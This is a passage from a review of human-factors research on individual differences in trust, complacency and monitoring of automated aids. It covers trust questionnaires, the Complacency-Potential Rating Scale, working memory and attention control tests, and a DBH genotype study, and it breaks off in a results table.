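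High expectations seem to predict how much people trust a system overall. People with higher expectations reported greater trust in two experiments with a simulated robot and in a study of F-16 pilots' views of a system that automatically prevents crashes into the ground. All-or-none thinking did not predict trust in any of the three groups. In the model above, high expectations would correspond to the starting point, *p₀*, and all-or-none thinking to the weight of an error, *m*. This would explain why all-or-none thinking matters mainly when people see the automation fail.

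Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023) have since revised the questionnaire in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, and they describe the second half of the schema as low forgiveness after a failure. The distinction matters in practice because an unforgiving operator can end up trusting an aid less than someone who never expected much of it, as in the table. Adding the two scales into a single score would hide this, because two people could have the same total even though one trusts automation steadily and the other gives up on it after its first few mistakes.

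### Predicting how a person's trust will change

Bhat and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, sorted 45 people into three groups by how their trust ratings changed over time. "Bayesian decision-makers" adjusted their trust to the evidence much as the model describes, "disbelievers" trusted the robot little throughout, and "oscillators" had trust that swung up and down. Disbelievers had expected less of automation than either of the other groups. The groups also differed in extraversion and agreeableness, but comparisons between pairs of groups were only marginally significant.

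Another experiment found the same patterns in a simulated surveillance task. The 130 participants tracked a target while a detector announced "Danger" or "Clear", correctly in 62% to 70% of cases, and they rated their trust 100 times. The groups differed in seven personal characteristics, but not in agreeableness. Disbelievers were the most neurotic and again expected the least of automation, while oscillators were the most extraverted and had the most positive moods. The most consistent result, useful but not very surprising, is that people who expect little of automation go on to distrust it.

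Researchers then used the seven characteristics to predict which group each participant belonged to. They trained several computer models on four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. The best model was right 73.1% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that personal characteristics can predict how trust will change.

The figure is less impressive given how common each pattern was. There were 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators, so the other 91 participants (70%) must have been Bayesian decision-makers. Someone who always guessed "Bayesian decision-maker" would have been right 70% of the time without looking at a questionnaire.

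The test group was also very small, with 26 people (a fifth of 130), so an accuracy of 73.1% means the model classified 19 of them correctly. The researchers kept the mix of patterns the same in the training and test groups, so about 18 of the 26 would have been Bayesian decision-makers. The model apparently classified one more person correctly than if it had guessed "Bayesian" for everyone.

The researchers also report a better result, that the model recognised 20 of the 25 disbelievers and 12 of the 14 oscillators. Since the test group had only 26 people, these counts must include participants from the training group, whose patterns the model had already seen. The researchers chose the seven characteristics because they had differed between the groups in the same 130 people, including those later used for the test, which makes the prediction look more accurate than it would be with new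 people. The study is therefore weak evidence that the patterns are predictable, though a larger one might still show that they are.

### From trust to action

Measuring how much people trust an aid would be more useful if it predicted what they will do. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this with students who steered a simulated ship away from collisions. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the students could comply or choose for themselves. After each encounter they got a score for keeping a safe distance, staying close to their course and following the rules of navigation. At the end they rated their trust from 1 to 10.

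In the first experiment, 72 students each faced 32 encounters that required a turn, and Caskade was wrong in four of them. Students who trusted it more also complied more (*r* = 0.45), but trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation in compliance. In the second experiment, with 56 students, Caskade was wrong in eight of the 32 encounters. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.59 for students who saw how confident Caskade was in each recommendation and 0.67 for those who did not, so trust accounted for about 35% and 45% of the variation, respectively.

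These correlations are fairly high for research of this kind. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence on the automation. A person may sincerely report much more trust in an improved aid and still check it nearly as often.

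The timing of the questionnaire may partly explain the higher figures. Pharmer and colleagues asked about trust after the students had seen the results of 40 encounters, and a student who had followed Caskade and scored well had good reason to say that they trusted it. Some of the correlation could therefore reflect the effect of behaviour on trust. An employer selecting or training operators would need to ask beforehand, and the correlation would probably be lower.

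In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, a six-item questionnaire on propensity to trust before the trials. The aviators then completed four five-minute trials on a version of the NASA task battery. They could switch on automation for any of the four subtasks whenever they wanted, and the system prompted them to do so when their performance slipped.

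Aviators with a higher propensity to trust reported more trust in this automation after using it, though the result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.047). But neither propensity to trust nor trust in this automation predicted how long they left it on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted a prompt. They were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high, and more likely to switch the automation on unprompted for steering and fuel management than for the other two subtasks. They used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable.

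With only 17 people, however, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a relationship as strong as the one in the first ship experiment. The same caution applies to the driving study by Tang and colleagues. They compared a semi-automated car, which the driver had to monitor, with a fully automated one. Trust before the drive did not reliably predict how drivers' monitoring, hazard detection or reaction times changed between the two. But with 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, and the largest they found was 0.34.

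Tang and colleagues found that men who trusted other people more reacted more slowly in the semi-automated car, even though they had trusted the automation less beforehand. They call this "social complacency". The idea rests on one result among many in a small group, and each driver met only five real hazards in each automated condition.

Other studies also disagree about whether personal characteristics predict use. *Can I get a second opinion?*, a thesis on a medical screening task, reports that they predicted trust but not whether people used the automation. Merritt and Ilgen found that propensity to trust and extraversion helped predict when students would use the luggage screener. Merritt and Ilgen's sample was many times larger than that of Ranes and colleagues, so a weak relationship between propensity to trust and use seems more likely than none.

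The relationship should be weak if many things besides trust affect what people do. Pharmer and colleagues point out that a high workload might make people comply more without changing how much they trust the aid, which fits what the aviators did. The type of automation may also matter. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes automation that is always present from automation that someone switches on and off. Caskade gave its advice every time, so the students only had to decide whether to take it. The aviators first had to decide whether they wanted any help. A person who trusts automation may still prefer to do a task by hand, especially if they are confident they can do it well.

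Research on AI has a similar gap. *Trust in AI Revisited* (2026) treats the intention to use AI as a consequence of the decision to trust it. But intentions are also self-reported, so a trust questionnaire that predicts them may not predict what people do when the AI gives them advice.

### From action to benefit

In both ship experiments, students who complied more did better. Compliance correlated with the overall score at 0.62 in the first experiment, and with the distance kept from the other ship at 0.59 and 0.48 for the two groups in the second. Trust correlated with the overall score at only 0.36 in the first experiment, which the researchers report as not significant. A correlation of that size would have been significant with all 72 students, so presumably fewer of them answered the question about trust.

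If propensity to trust affects the score only through trust and compliance, its correlation with the score is the product of the three links, and so is weaker than any of them. Suppose that propensity correlates at 0.40 with trust in a particular aid, and that the other two links are as strong as in the first ship experiment. Its correlation with the score is then 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.62, or about 0.11, which means it accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in scores. Pharmer and colleagues had no condition without the aid, so these are correlations with how well people did with Caskade, which may differ from how much they gained from it.

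Whether greater compliance is a good thing also depends on the aid. Suppose an operator follows the aid in a share *q* of cases, picked without regard to whether it is right, and relies on their own judgement in the rest. If the aid's reliability is *r* and the operator's unaided accuracy is *U*, their benefit is

*B* = *q*·(*r* − *U*)

If trust affects only *q*, more trust increases the benefit when the aid is more accurate than the operator and reduces it when the aid is less accurate. The ranking of the trusting and checking operators reversed for much the same reason. Studies of different aids could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether trusting people benefit more.

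Ranes and colleagues found that aviators' scores rose by about one point for every extra 10% of the time they had the automation on. If trust had predicted use, more trusting aviators would presumably have scored higher.

People can do better than the formula suggests if they follow the aid more often when it is right than when it is wrong. In the second ship experiment, students complied with 75% of correct recommendations and 57% of wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. In the first, the difference between 72% and 68% was not significant. A single rating of trust doesn't capture this ability. Someone who follows nearly all the good advice and rejects nearly all the bad might give the same rating as someone who accepts and rejects advice at random.

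A trust questionnaire may therefore predict particular problems better than it predicts benefit. People with low expectations may neglect a good aid at first, and people who think in all-or-none terms may abandon it after an error. In either case, an employer could explain when the aid tends to fail and why. High trust is harder to interpret. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust* mentions earlier observations that people who trust automation more may look at it less, which does harm mainly when the automation fails.

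An employer who used a trust score to predict who will benefit from an aid would also have to know how reliable the aid is and how accurate each person is without it. The employer could already tell from those two numbers whether a person should follow the aid more often, and the trust score would add only a rough guess about whether they will.

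## Who monitors too little: complacency potential

Trust questionnaires measure what people believe about automation, not how often they check it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also tried to measure the tendency to check too little, which they call complacency potential. The idea came from an experiment in which people missed failures they were able to see.

### The 1993 experiment

Earlier researchers had looked for complacency in a simulated air traffic task with an automated aid that failed twice in two hours. Participants reacted slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh suspected that the task had been too short and too simple, because pilots who report complacency are usually doing several things at once.

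Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, therefore had participants do three tasks at once in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while watching for any gauge malfunctions that the computer missed. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed at either 56.25% or 87.5%, according to Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*. For the others, it switched between these levels every ten minutes.

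Participants caught 82% of the failures when the automation's reliability varied but only 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When reliability was constant, people did about as badly with automation that missed nearly half of the malfunctions as with automation that missed one in eight. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied. They could evidently recognise a failure, but missed many when they also had to steer and manage fuel. In a later experiment, which Prinzel also describes, Singh and colleagues moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, and people still missed failures.

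The researchers explained the effect of constant reliability using what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. A person forms an impression of something when there is no reason to think hard about it, and does not reconsider the impression when the thing later becomes important. Automation that behaves the same way for two hours gives an operator little reason to reconsider.

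Individuals varied widely around these averages. In one ten-minute block, as many as half of the people whose automation had constant reliability caught no failures. If the group's average in that block was close to its overall 33%, the other half must have caught about two thirds of the failures on average.

Some of this spread could be luck, however. The automation caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions at the higher reliability level and 9 of every 16 at the lower. If each block had 16 malfunctions, participants had only two left to catch at the higher level and seven at the lower. Someone with a 33% chance of catching each one would miss both 45% of the time, but would miss all seven only about 6% of the time. To conclude that some people were much more complacent than others, one would need to know whether the same people missed failures in block after block.

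### Measuring the potential

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, proposed that a favourable attitude to automation is only a potential for complacency, not complacency itself. One of their examples comes from a pilot's incident report. Air traffic control had told a crew to cross a point at 24,000 feet. The captain then entered a new cruising speed and altitude in the flight computer, and this erased the crossing instruction. Neither pilot had the page open that would have shown it was missing, and the aircraft crossed the point 1,000 feet too high. The captain blamed the crew's confidence in the computer, but presumably they had been just as confident on many flights where nothing went wrong.

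On this view, the attitude leads to complacent behaviour only when combined with another factor, such as high workload, fatigue, poor communication or inexperience with the equipment. A questionnaire could therefore measure complacency potential well and still not predict complacent behaviour when people have only one task.

Singh and colleagues began with 100 statements about automation and kept 20 for their Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. Four of the 20 were fillers that did not count towards the score. People rate each statement from 1 to 5, so scores can range from 16 to 80. A sample of 139 students averaged about 58. Most of the statements concern everyday technology. One is that the respondent would choose computer-aided laser surgery for a tumour because it is safer than manual surgery, and another is that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

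Forty-four of the students answered again three months later, and their two scores correlated at 0.87. Singh and colleagues also reported an internal consistency of 0.90, which would mean that the 16 scored statements agreed closely in how they ranked people. But this is hard to square with their factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. The largest factor had an eigenvalue (the amount of variation it explains, in units of one statement) of 3.05, or 19% of the total. For *k* statements whose largest eigenvalue is *λ*, internal consistency in its standardised form cannot exceed

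*k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − 1/*λ*)

With *k* = 16 and *λ* = 3.05, the limit is about 0.72. Merritt and colleagues (2019) gave the 12 published statements to 475 people and found an internal consistency of 0.74. The scale is therefore probably less reliable than its developers believed, which would weaken its correlation with any other measure.

### Does the scale predict missed failures?

Complacency potential was first tested against behaviour in a small study, Singh's (1993) *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, in which 24 people without pilot training did the same three tasks. After a split at the median score, complacency potential correlated with the detection of failures at −0.42, but only among the high scorers. Singh calls the relationship "modest" in the abstract.

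Even that may be generous. With 12 people, half the sample of 24, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval around −0.42 runs from about −0.80 to +0.20. There is also little reason to think that the scale works only for high scorers. If the true correlation were the same in both halves, a gap of 0.42 between two such small groups could easily arise by chance. The study also measured extraversion and energetic arousal, and testing several traits in several subgroups makes a chance finding more likely. Detection also depended heavily on whether reliability was constant or variable. Unless the analysis allowed for this, a few extra high scorers in one condition could have created the correlation or hidden a stronger one.

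*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a larger test, which Prinzel, Holly DeVries and two colleagues published in 2001. Forty students did the three tasks in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. Those who scored above the median on complacency potential were worse at monitoring the automated system, as the theory predicts. DeVries's master's thesis, *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures* (2001), reaches the same conclusion using the same three personality measures. It probably describes the same experiment, so it should not count as a second replication.

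However, the high scorers were also worse at steering, which they did by hand. If complacent people miss failures because they shift their attention from the automation to their other tasks, they should steer at least as well as everyone else. The high scorers may instead have been less attentive in general. Complacency potential correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. If the high scorers were less attentive in general, they would also do badly at monitoring the gauges without automation, and their scores would not predict how much automation helps them.

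In a 2002 study, Prinzel called self-efficacy, here a person's confidence in their own ability to monitor, a "double-edged sword". It reduced the potential for complacency, but it also limited how people used automation to manage their workload and made other lapses of awareness more likely. An employer who selected operators for being unlikely to become complacent might therefore end up with people who use automation less when they are busy.

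### A scale about monitoring

By 2019 some of the original statements were out of date, including ones about video recorders and library card catalogues. Merritt and colleagues' more basic objection was that the old scale was mostly about trusting machines, whereas researchers had come to see complacency as a matter of attention. Merritt's team wrote ten new statements, which formed two nearly unrelated scales (*r* = 0.14), one about using automation to relieve a heavy workload and one about monitoring. The monitoring scale includes the statement "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time."

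The old scale correlated at 0.54 with both propensity to trust machines and the new workload scale, but at only 0.05 with the monitoring scale. Someone can evidently be enthusiastic about automation and still believe in monitoring it. Answers also depended on how Merritt and colleagues worded the question. Most people agreed that they should pay attention to how an automated aid performs, but respondents were about evenly divided on whether this is usually necessary while the aid is running.

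Merritt and colleagues then asked the respondents to imagine being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, and to say how often they would monitor the automation. Those who thought monitoring unnecessary said they would do less of it (*r* = −0.38). The old scale was almost unrelated to these answers (*r* = −0.08). Adding the two new scales to all the older questionnaires, including those on trust and the perfect automation schema, raised the share of variation explained from 6% to 16%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the monitoring scale.

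This is a better result than the old scale's, but the test was much easier. Someone who has just agreed that monitoring is a waste of time probably won't then say they would monitor constantly. Both answers are self-reports from the same sitting, and nobody had to give up anything to check a real machine. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that actual monitoring would provide stronger evidence, and suggest measuring it with eye tracking. Metzger and Parasuraman had already done this in 2005, and found that operators who missed an automation failure had looked less at the part of the screen that would have revealed it.

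### The 2010 model

In the 1993 work, complacency potential was an attitude to automation in general. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, presented in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, narrows it to a tendency to be less attentive towards one particular system.

Complacency potential depends on the operator's attitudes to technology, self-efficacy and personality. It also depends on how reliable and consistent the system is, how much of the work it does, and how many other tasks compete for the operator's attention. When complacency potential is high, the operator withdraws attention from the automation, either by looking at it less or by looking without taking in what it shows. This does no visible harm while the automation is working, but when it fails, the operator may miss the failure or follow bad advice.

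Experience then changes the potential. A long period without trouble makes the operator less attentive, while an error with noticeable consequences makes them more careful. Two people who differ only slightly on a questionnaire could therefore come to behave very differently, depending on which errors each happens to see. Suppose an aid is wrong in 5 of 100 cases, and an operator discovers an error only by checking that case. An operator who checks half of the cases, chosen at random, has only a 3% chance of discovering none of the five errors. One who checks a tenth of them has a 59% chance of discovering none, and may then reasonably conclude that even this much checking is unnecessary.

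The narrower meaning makes it harder to design a general test. A questionnaire about automation in general can measure only the person's influence on monitoring, and the system and the situation may matter more. The same operator might watch a new autopilot closely but hardly glance at a familiar fuel gauge. Questions about a particular system would probably predict behaviour better. But the answers would partly reflect experience with that system, so an employer could not use them to choose among applicants who had never seen it.

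### Is rare checking a mistake?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000. An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything at once, and should look least often at whatever is least likely to go wrong. Even an operator who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures, so to prove complacency, researchers must work out how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often.

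The 1993 task can illustrate the objection, with a few assumptions. Suppose each ten-minute block has 16 malfunctions, each stays visible for ten seconds, and every glance at the gauges worsens steering by the same small amount. To catch every malfunction the automation misses, the operator must glance every ten seconds, or 60 times per block. If the automation is 87.5% reliable, it misses two malfunctions, so the operator makes 30 glances for each one caught. If it is 56.25% reliable, it misses seven, and the operator makes about nine glances for each.

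Glancing half as often catches half as many failures on average, so the cost of each catch stays the same. More generally, if the automation misses *f* malfunctions a minute and each is visible for *t* minutes, checking pays only when

*L* / *c* > 1 / (*f*·*t*)

where *L* is the harm from leaving a failure uncorrected and *c* is the cost of a glance. If *L* is 20 times *c*, an operator with the less reliable automation should check all the time, and one with the more reliable automation should never check. The second operator would catch nothing, and would be making no mistake.

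Looking away from the steering task also does more harm for some people than for others. Someone who finds steering easy loses little, but someone who is struggling may lose control of the target. With the more reliable automation, an operator for whom *L* is 35 times *c* should check constantly, and one for whom it is 25 times *c* should not check at all. Some of the participants who caught no failures in 1993 could therefore have been bad at steering rather than complacent.

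But the objection does not explain all of the results. Automation that alternated between the two levels missed an average of 4.5 of every 16 malfunctions, while the constant 56.25% automation missed seven. People with the constant automation had more reason to check, yet caught far fewer failures. Unless they cared less about failures or found steering harder, they were checking too little. They may not have known it, since people who rarely look at the gauges do not find out how much they are missing.

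Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey offered a way to measure complacency without waiting for the automation to fail. In their 2008 experiment, an aid diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The researchers knew which readings an operator needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could compare these with the readings each operator checked. An operator who checked three of the four necessary readings would have done 75% of a full verification, even if the diagnosis was right. People who had experienced failures of the aid in training checked more.

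The benchmark answers half of the objection. A researcher can observe how much each person checks in every case, including those in which the aid is right, instead of inferring complacency from a missed failure. But someone still has to decide how much checking is enough, and full verification is not necessarily optimal. If verifying a diagnosis takes effort *v* and acting on a wrong one does harm *L*, measured in the same units, verification is worthwhile on average only when (1 − *r*)·*L* is greater than *v*, where *r* is the aid's reliability. At a reliability of 0.95, the harm has to be more than 20 times the effort, and at 0.99 more than 100 times. Partial checking may be better if two of the readings would reveal most errors. And an operator who fully verifies every diagnosis may save little effort by using the aid.

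Many workplaces already have a written norm for how much operators should check. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, and only one person on board survived. Prinzel recounts that the crew had not extended the flaps and slats on the wings, and that the system that should have warned them was not working. Investigators attributed the accident to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist. Because the checklist set the norm, the airline could say that the crew had checked too little without a theory of optimal attention. A written norm at least applies to every operator, though whether it is a good one depends on the same trade-offs.

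The Bahner measure has a more practical advantage for predicting who will monitor too little. An operator may face only a few failures in an experiment, so the number they catch depends a lot on luck, but they make many more decisions about whether to check a reading. Comparing the monitoring scale with those decisions would be a much fairer test of complacency potential than anything Singh or Prinzel and their colleagues did with the original scale.

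## Working memory and attention control: ability tests and genetic studies

Checking an aid's advice helps only if the operator can tell when the advice is wrong, so some researchers have looked to mental abilities rather than attitudes to explain individual differences. Ability tests may also be better than questionnaires for selecting operators, because an applicant can easily claim to be a careful monitor but cannot fake a good memory.

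### Why working memory should matter

Several of the experiments use versions of the same targeting task. A map shows three enemy units, several friendly ones and a headquarters, and the operator usually has ten seconds to pair an enemy unit with the friendly unit best placed to attack it. An aid recommends a pair, such as "E2-A3". To check the recommendation from the map, the operator has to estimate the distance between the two units, then estimate the distances for other pairs while remembering which distance belongs to which pair. If two pairs are equally close, the distance to headquarters decides. An operator who forgets the first estimate while making the second must start again or accept the recommendation.

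Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, gives a second reason. People with poor working memory may lose track of how often the aid has failed and so overestimate its reliability. This is less convincing, because failures can be minutes apart and working memory holds information for only a few seconds.

Leidheiser measured working memory with automated operation span, a common test in which people solve simple arithmetic problems, see a letter after each one, and then try to recall the letters in order. The sets are three to seven letters long, and only perfectly recalled sets count, for a maximum score of 75. The arithmetic stops people from repeating the letters to themselves, so the test is reasonably similar to the work of an operator who has to remember one distance while working out another.

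### Larger gains and larger losses

Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin tested several degrees of automation in *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016). A higher degree of automation improved performance when the automation was correct and worsened it when the automation was wrong, especially for people with lower working memory, who also trusted the automation more.

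So did they benefit more or less overall? That depends on how strongly working memory affects performance in each situation. Suppose that one standard deviation of working memory adds *s_U* percentage points to a person's accuracy without the aid, *s_c* points when the aid is right and *s_w* points when it is wrong. With an aid of reliability *r*, one standard deviation then changes the benefit by

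*r*·*s_c* + (1 − *r*)·*s_w* − *s_U*

Suppose that better working memory adds 5 points to an operator's score without the aid. It adds 1 point when the aid is right, because the operator can just follow it, and 10 points when the aid is wrong. At a reliability of 0.80, the formula gives 0.8 + 2 − 5, or −2.2 points, so people with better working memory benefit less from the aid. They benefit more only if the aid is right less than about 56% of the time.

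With these invented numbers, a person with poor working memory gains more from any reasonably good aid, despite being much worse at catching its mistakes. An employer could therefore use the same test score to argue for or against giving this person the aid. The higher trust that Rovira and colleagues found in people with lower working memory might also be partly justified, since a good aid helps them more.

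### Supervising several vehicles

Researchers at George Mason University, where Parasuraman worked, studied working memory in people supervising unmanned vehicles. Leidheiser cites a 2010 experiment by Ewart de Visser and colleagues in which people with greater working memory capacity performed better with automation. In *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles* (2014), McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues tested two-person teams on a simulated air defence task with two levels of workload and an automated aid at three levels of reliability. Reliable automation limited the drop in performance when workload rose.

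McKendrick and colleagues tested the team members' verbal and spatial working memory. The team's average spatial score predicted performance better than the other memory measures did. This makes sense for a task that involves tracking aircraft positions, and it suggests that an employer should choose a memory test that resembles the job. But teams with better memory may simply have been better at air defence, without gaining more from the aid.

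The university's Human-Automation Interaction Lab also describes a study of single operators on the same task, which comes closer to showing who gained from the aid. Working memory was "a strong mediator" of how workload and the aid's reliability affected performance. Presumably this means that the effects differed between people with good and poor working memory, since a more reliable aid can hardly change how much a person can remember. The researchers also built statistical models that predict performance from a person's working memory, including in untested conditions such as supervising more vehicles.

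Working memory may matter more when failures come in succession. In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, Jipp had 85 people monitor automated aircraft functions. For some of them, a second failure followed the first. People reacted more slowly to the second failure, a delay called cognitive lock-up. Those with better working memory and sustained attention reacted faster, but their advantage was small at the first failure and larger at later ones.

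A plausible explanation is that an operator has to keep the first problem in mind while watching for the second. Experiments that end after a single failure, like the one with the robotic arm, may therefore underestimate how much these abilities matter. But people with better attention would probably also react faster without automation, so Jipp's result concerns who copes best with failures, not who gains most from the aid.

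### An experiment that found no effect

Leidheiser gave the targeting task to 40 students and 42 adults aged 65 to 75. The participants also had to respond to a radio call sign. In half the trials, the aid listed the distances for all nine possible pairs. In the other half, it listed only the three best pairs, with the shortest distance at the top. The distances were wrong in 20% of trials.

With the shorter list, people chose the best pair in about 77% of trials when the aid was right and only 44% when it was wrong. Accuracy with wrong advice varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points in both age groups. Each person saw only 16 wrong lists of this kind, but if everyone had been equally able, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 12 points. Some people were therefore much better than others at catching the aid's errors in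 this session.

After allowing for age, working memory accounted for 1.3% of the variation in Leidheiser's measure of complacency, which was not statistically significant. People with better working memory tended to be slightly more complacent, the opposite of what was expected.

The comparison between age groups also counts against working memory. The older adults averaged 23 on the memory test and the students 38, a gap of about one standard deviation, yet both groups were right in 44% of the trials in which the shorter list was wrong. However, the older adults had 20 seconds for each trial and the students ten, so the extra time may have made up for poorer memory. In a 2020 master's thesis, *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults’ Performance*, Textor likewise found that wrong advice hurt older adults no more than younger ones.

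The way Leidheiser measured complacency weakens the thesis's null result. Leidheiser subtracted each person's accuracy when the aid was wrong from their accuracy when it was right, did the same for response time, and added the two differences after putting them on a common scale. But people took almost as long with wrong lists as with right ones (for the students, 4.92 seconds and 4.91 seconds). The time difference therefore probably added mostly noise, which would have hidden part of any relationship with accuracy.

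Leidheiser found that among older adults, working memory accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy with the longer list and 11% with the shorter one, and concluded that the longer list demanded more of working memory. The two percentages correspond to correlations of 0.43 and 0.34, and with 42 people, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Among the students, working memory did not predict accuracy with either list.

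### Attention control as an alternative

Pak, McLaughlin and Engle (2023) point out in *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors* that working memory tests combine memory storage with attention control, the ability to keep attention on a goal and shift it deliberately despite distraction. In the operation span test, one person may fail because they cannot store seven letters, and another because the arithmetic distracts them. If only the second problem matters for using automation, that could explain why the tests predict performance in some experiments and not in others.

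Randall Engle proposed in 2002 that attention control explains why working memory correlates with other abilities, such as fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). In *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, Lee and Engle (2026) review research in six areas and conclude that many apparent effects of working memory reflect attention control, though how many varies by area.

Textor (2023) tested this idea with automation in *The Role of Attention Control in Automation Performance*, a dissertation supervised by Pak. In the first study, people with better working memory made more accurate decisions when the automation only provided information, but not when it recommended a decision. Textor's explanation is that people with lower attention control gained more than others from the higher level of automation. In the second study, adding attention control to working memory improved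 the prediction of accuracy in most conditions.

Textor, Pak and two colleagues published a related paper in 2026, which catlab, Pak's laboratory at Clemson University, summarises. Participants took ability tests, then did a targeting task unaided, with an aid that provided information, or with one that recommended decisions. The decision aid supported working memory only when it was reliable. Attention control predicted performance at every level of automation.

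If good attention control adds the same number of points with and without the aid, people who have it would do better in every condition but gain no more from automation than anyone else. Working memory would predict who gains from a reliable decision aid. People with lower working memory would gain more, because the aid takes over the part of the task that requires it.

Attention control seems to matter for demanding work in general. In a 2024 paper, Mashburn and colleagues had people monitor and complete several tasks at once. In an online sample of 474 people, short tests of attention control predicted performance after controlling for the other measures, while two tests of acquired knowledge added nothing beyond attention control. In a second sample of 321, attention control accounted for the relationship between performance and a military coordination test, though a knowledge test and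 processing speed also added to the prediction. An employer hiring for a busy control room might reasonably use such tests, but they would not show whether to give a particular person more automation.

Textor's first study suggests that people with low attention control gain more from a decision aid, which conflicts with the simplest reading of the 2026 paper. The dissertation and the paper may share data. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Pak, Engle and their colleagues, who are testing a theory that Engle proposed.

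Other psychologists doubt that attention control is a single ability. The Psychonomic Society's *How attentional control got too much attention* describes work by Alodie Rey-Mermet, Henrik Singmann and Klaus Oberauer, who found that it "might not exist the way we thought". Researchers usually measure it with several tasks that require people to resist distraction. If people can do well on one task and badly on another, the choice of task could determine whether attention control predicts anything about automation.

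A more direct approach is to choose an ability and then automate the part of the task that depends on it. In *One size fits one*, Greenwell-Barnden, Bender and colleagues (2019) argue that earlier studies could not explain why an ability was related to the effects of automation, because the automation had not been designed to assist that ability. They measured how well people could do two tasks at once, then gave them a simulated air traffic task with or without automation meant to help with multitasking.

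Multitasking ability changed the effect of automation on two routine jobs, accepting aircraft into the sector and handing them off to the next. It did not change the effect on conflict detection or situation awareness, although better and worse multitaskers differed on both. Automation had not improved either of these on average. The trait-by-automation interaction thus appeared only on the routine jobs, as one would expect if the automation was replacing the ability.

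### Recovering trust after failures

Abilities may also affect what people learn from an aid's failures. In another catlab paper, Connie Ku and colleagues had 111 people do arithmetic while monitoring an automated memory aid. The aid was always right at first, then right 65% of the time, then always right again. Everyone lost trust at about the same rate when the errors began. People with better working memory and higher fluid intelligence regained more trust once the aid recovered, and those with better attention control adjusted their trust more closely to the aid's history.

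Regaining trust was appropriate because the aid had become reliable again. People with better working memory were also less inclined to think about automation in all-or-none terms, which may partly explain why they forgave the errors. Rovira and colleagues, by contrast, found that people with lower working memory trusted automation more. Both findings could be true if better working memory helps people follow the evidence, which sometimes justifies more trust and sometimes less.

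The finding about working memory is uncertain, however. Ku's (2024) master's thesis, *The Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Trust Recovery*, probably reports the same experiment. Ku also found that fluid intelligence predicted the recovery of trust, but found that working memory did not. If the data are the same, whether working memory predicts recovery depends on the analysis.

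Fluid intelligence also predicted how students used AI. Pak and colleagues gave 398 undergraduates 30 quiz questions. Students could answer each question alone, discuss it with a chatbot, or leave it entirely to the AI. Those with higher fluid intelligence consulted the chatbot more but left questions entirely to the AI less often. A study that only recorded whether students used AI would have combined these two results.

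### The DBH study

Twin studies suggest that genes account for much of the variation in working memory. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012), Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues therefore looked for a gene that predicts how people respond to wrong advice.

Dopamine beta hydroxylase, or DBH, is an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine. Both dopamine and norepinephrine are chemical messengers that affect the prefrontal cortex, a brain area important for working memory. People with less DBH activity should have more dopamine relative to norepinephrine. The group had already linked a variant of the DBH gene to performance on a simple test of spatial working memory, and expected people with low DBH activity to be better at catching an automated aid's mistakes.

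The researchers tested two sites in the gene in 795 people. At each site, one version is associated with lower enzyme activity. The researchers chose 50 people who had two copies of the low-activity version at both sites and 50 who had two copies of the high-activity version at both. The groups had the same average age, 20.7 years, and almost the same ratio of men to women.

Participants practised the targeting task, then did 50 trials without an aid, 50 with an aid that was always right, and 200 with an aid that was right 80% of the time. The researchers told them only that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. Before deciding, participants could click a button to see the distances between the recommended units and headquarters. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

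| | Low DBH activity | High DBH activity |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9 | 82.5 |
| Aid always right | 94.0 | 93.6 |
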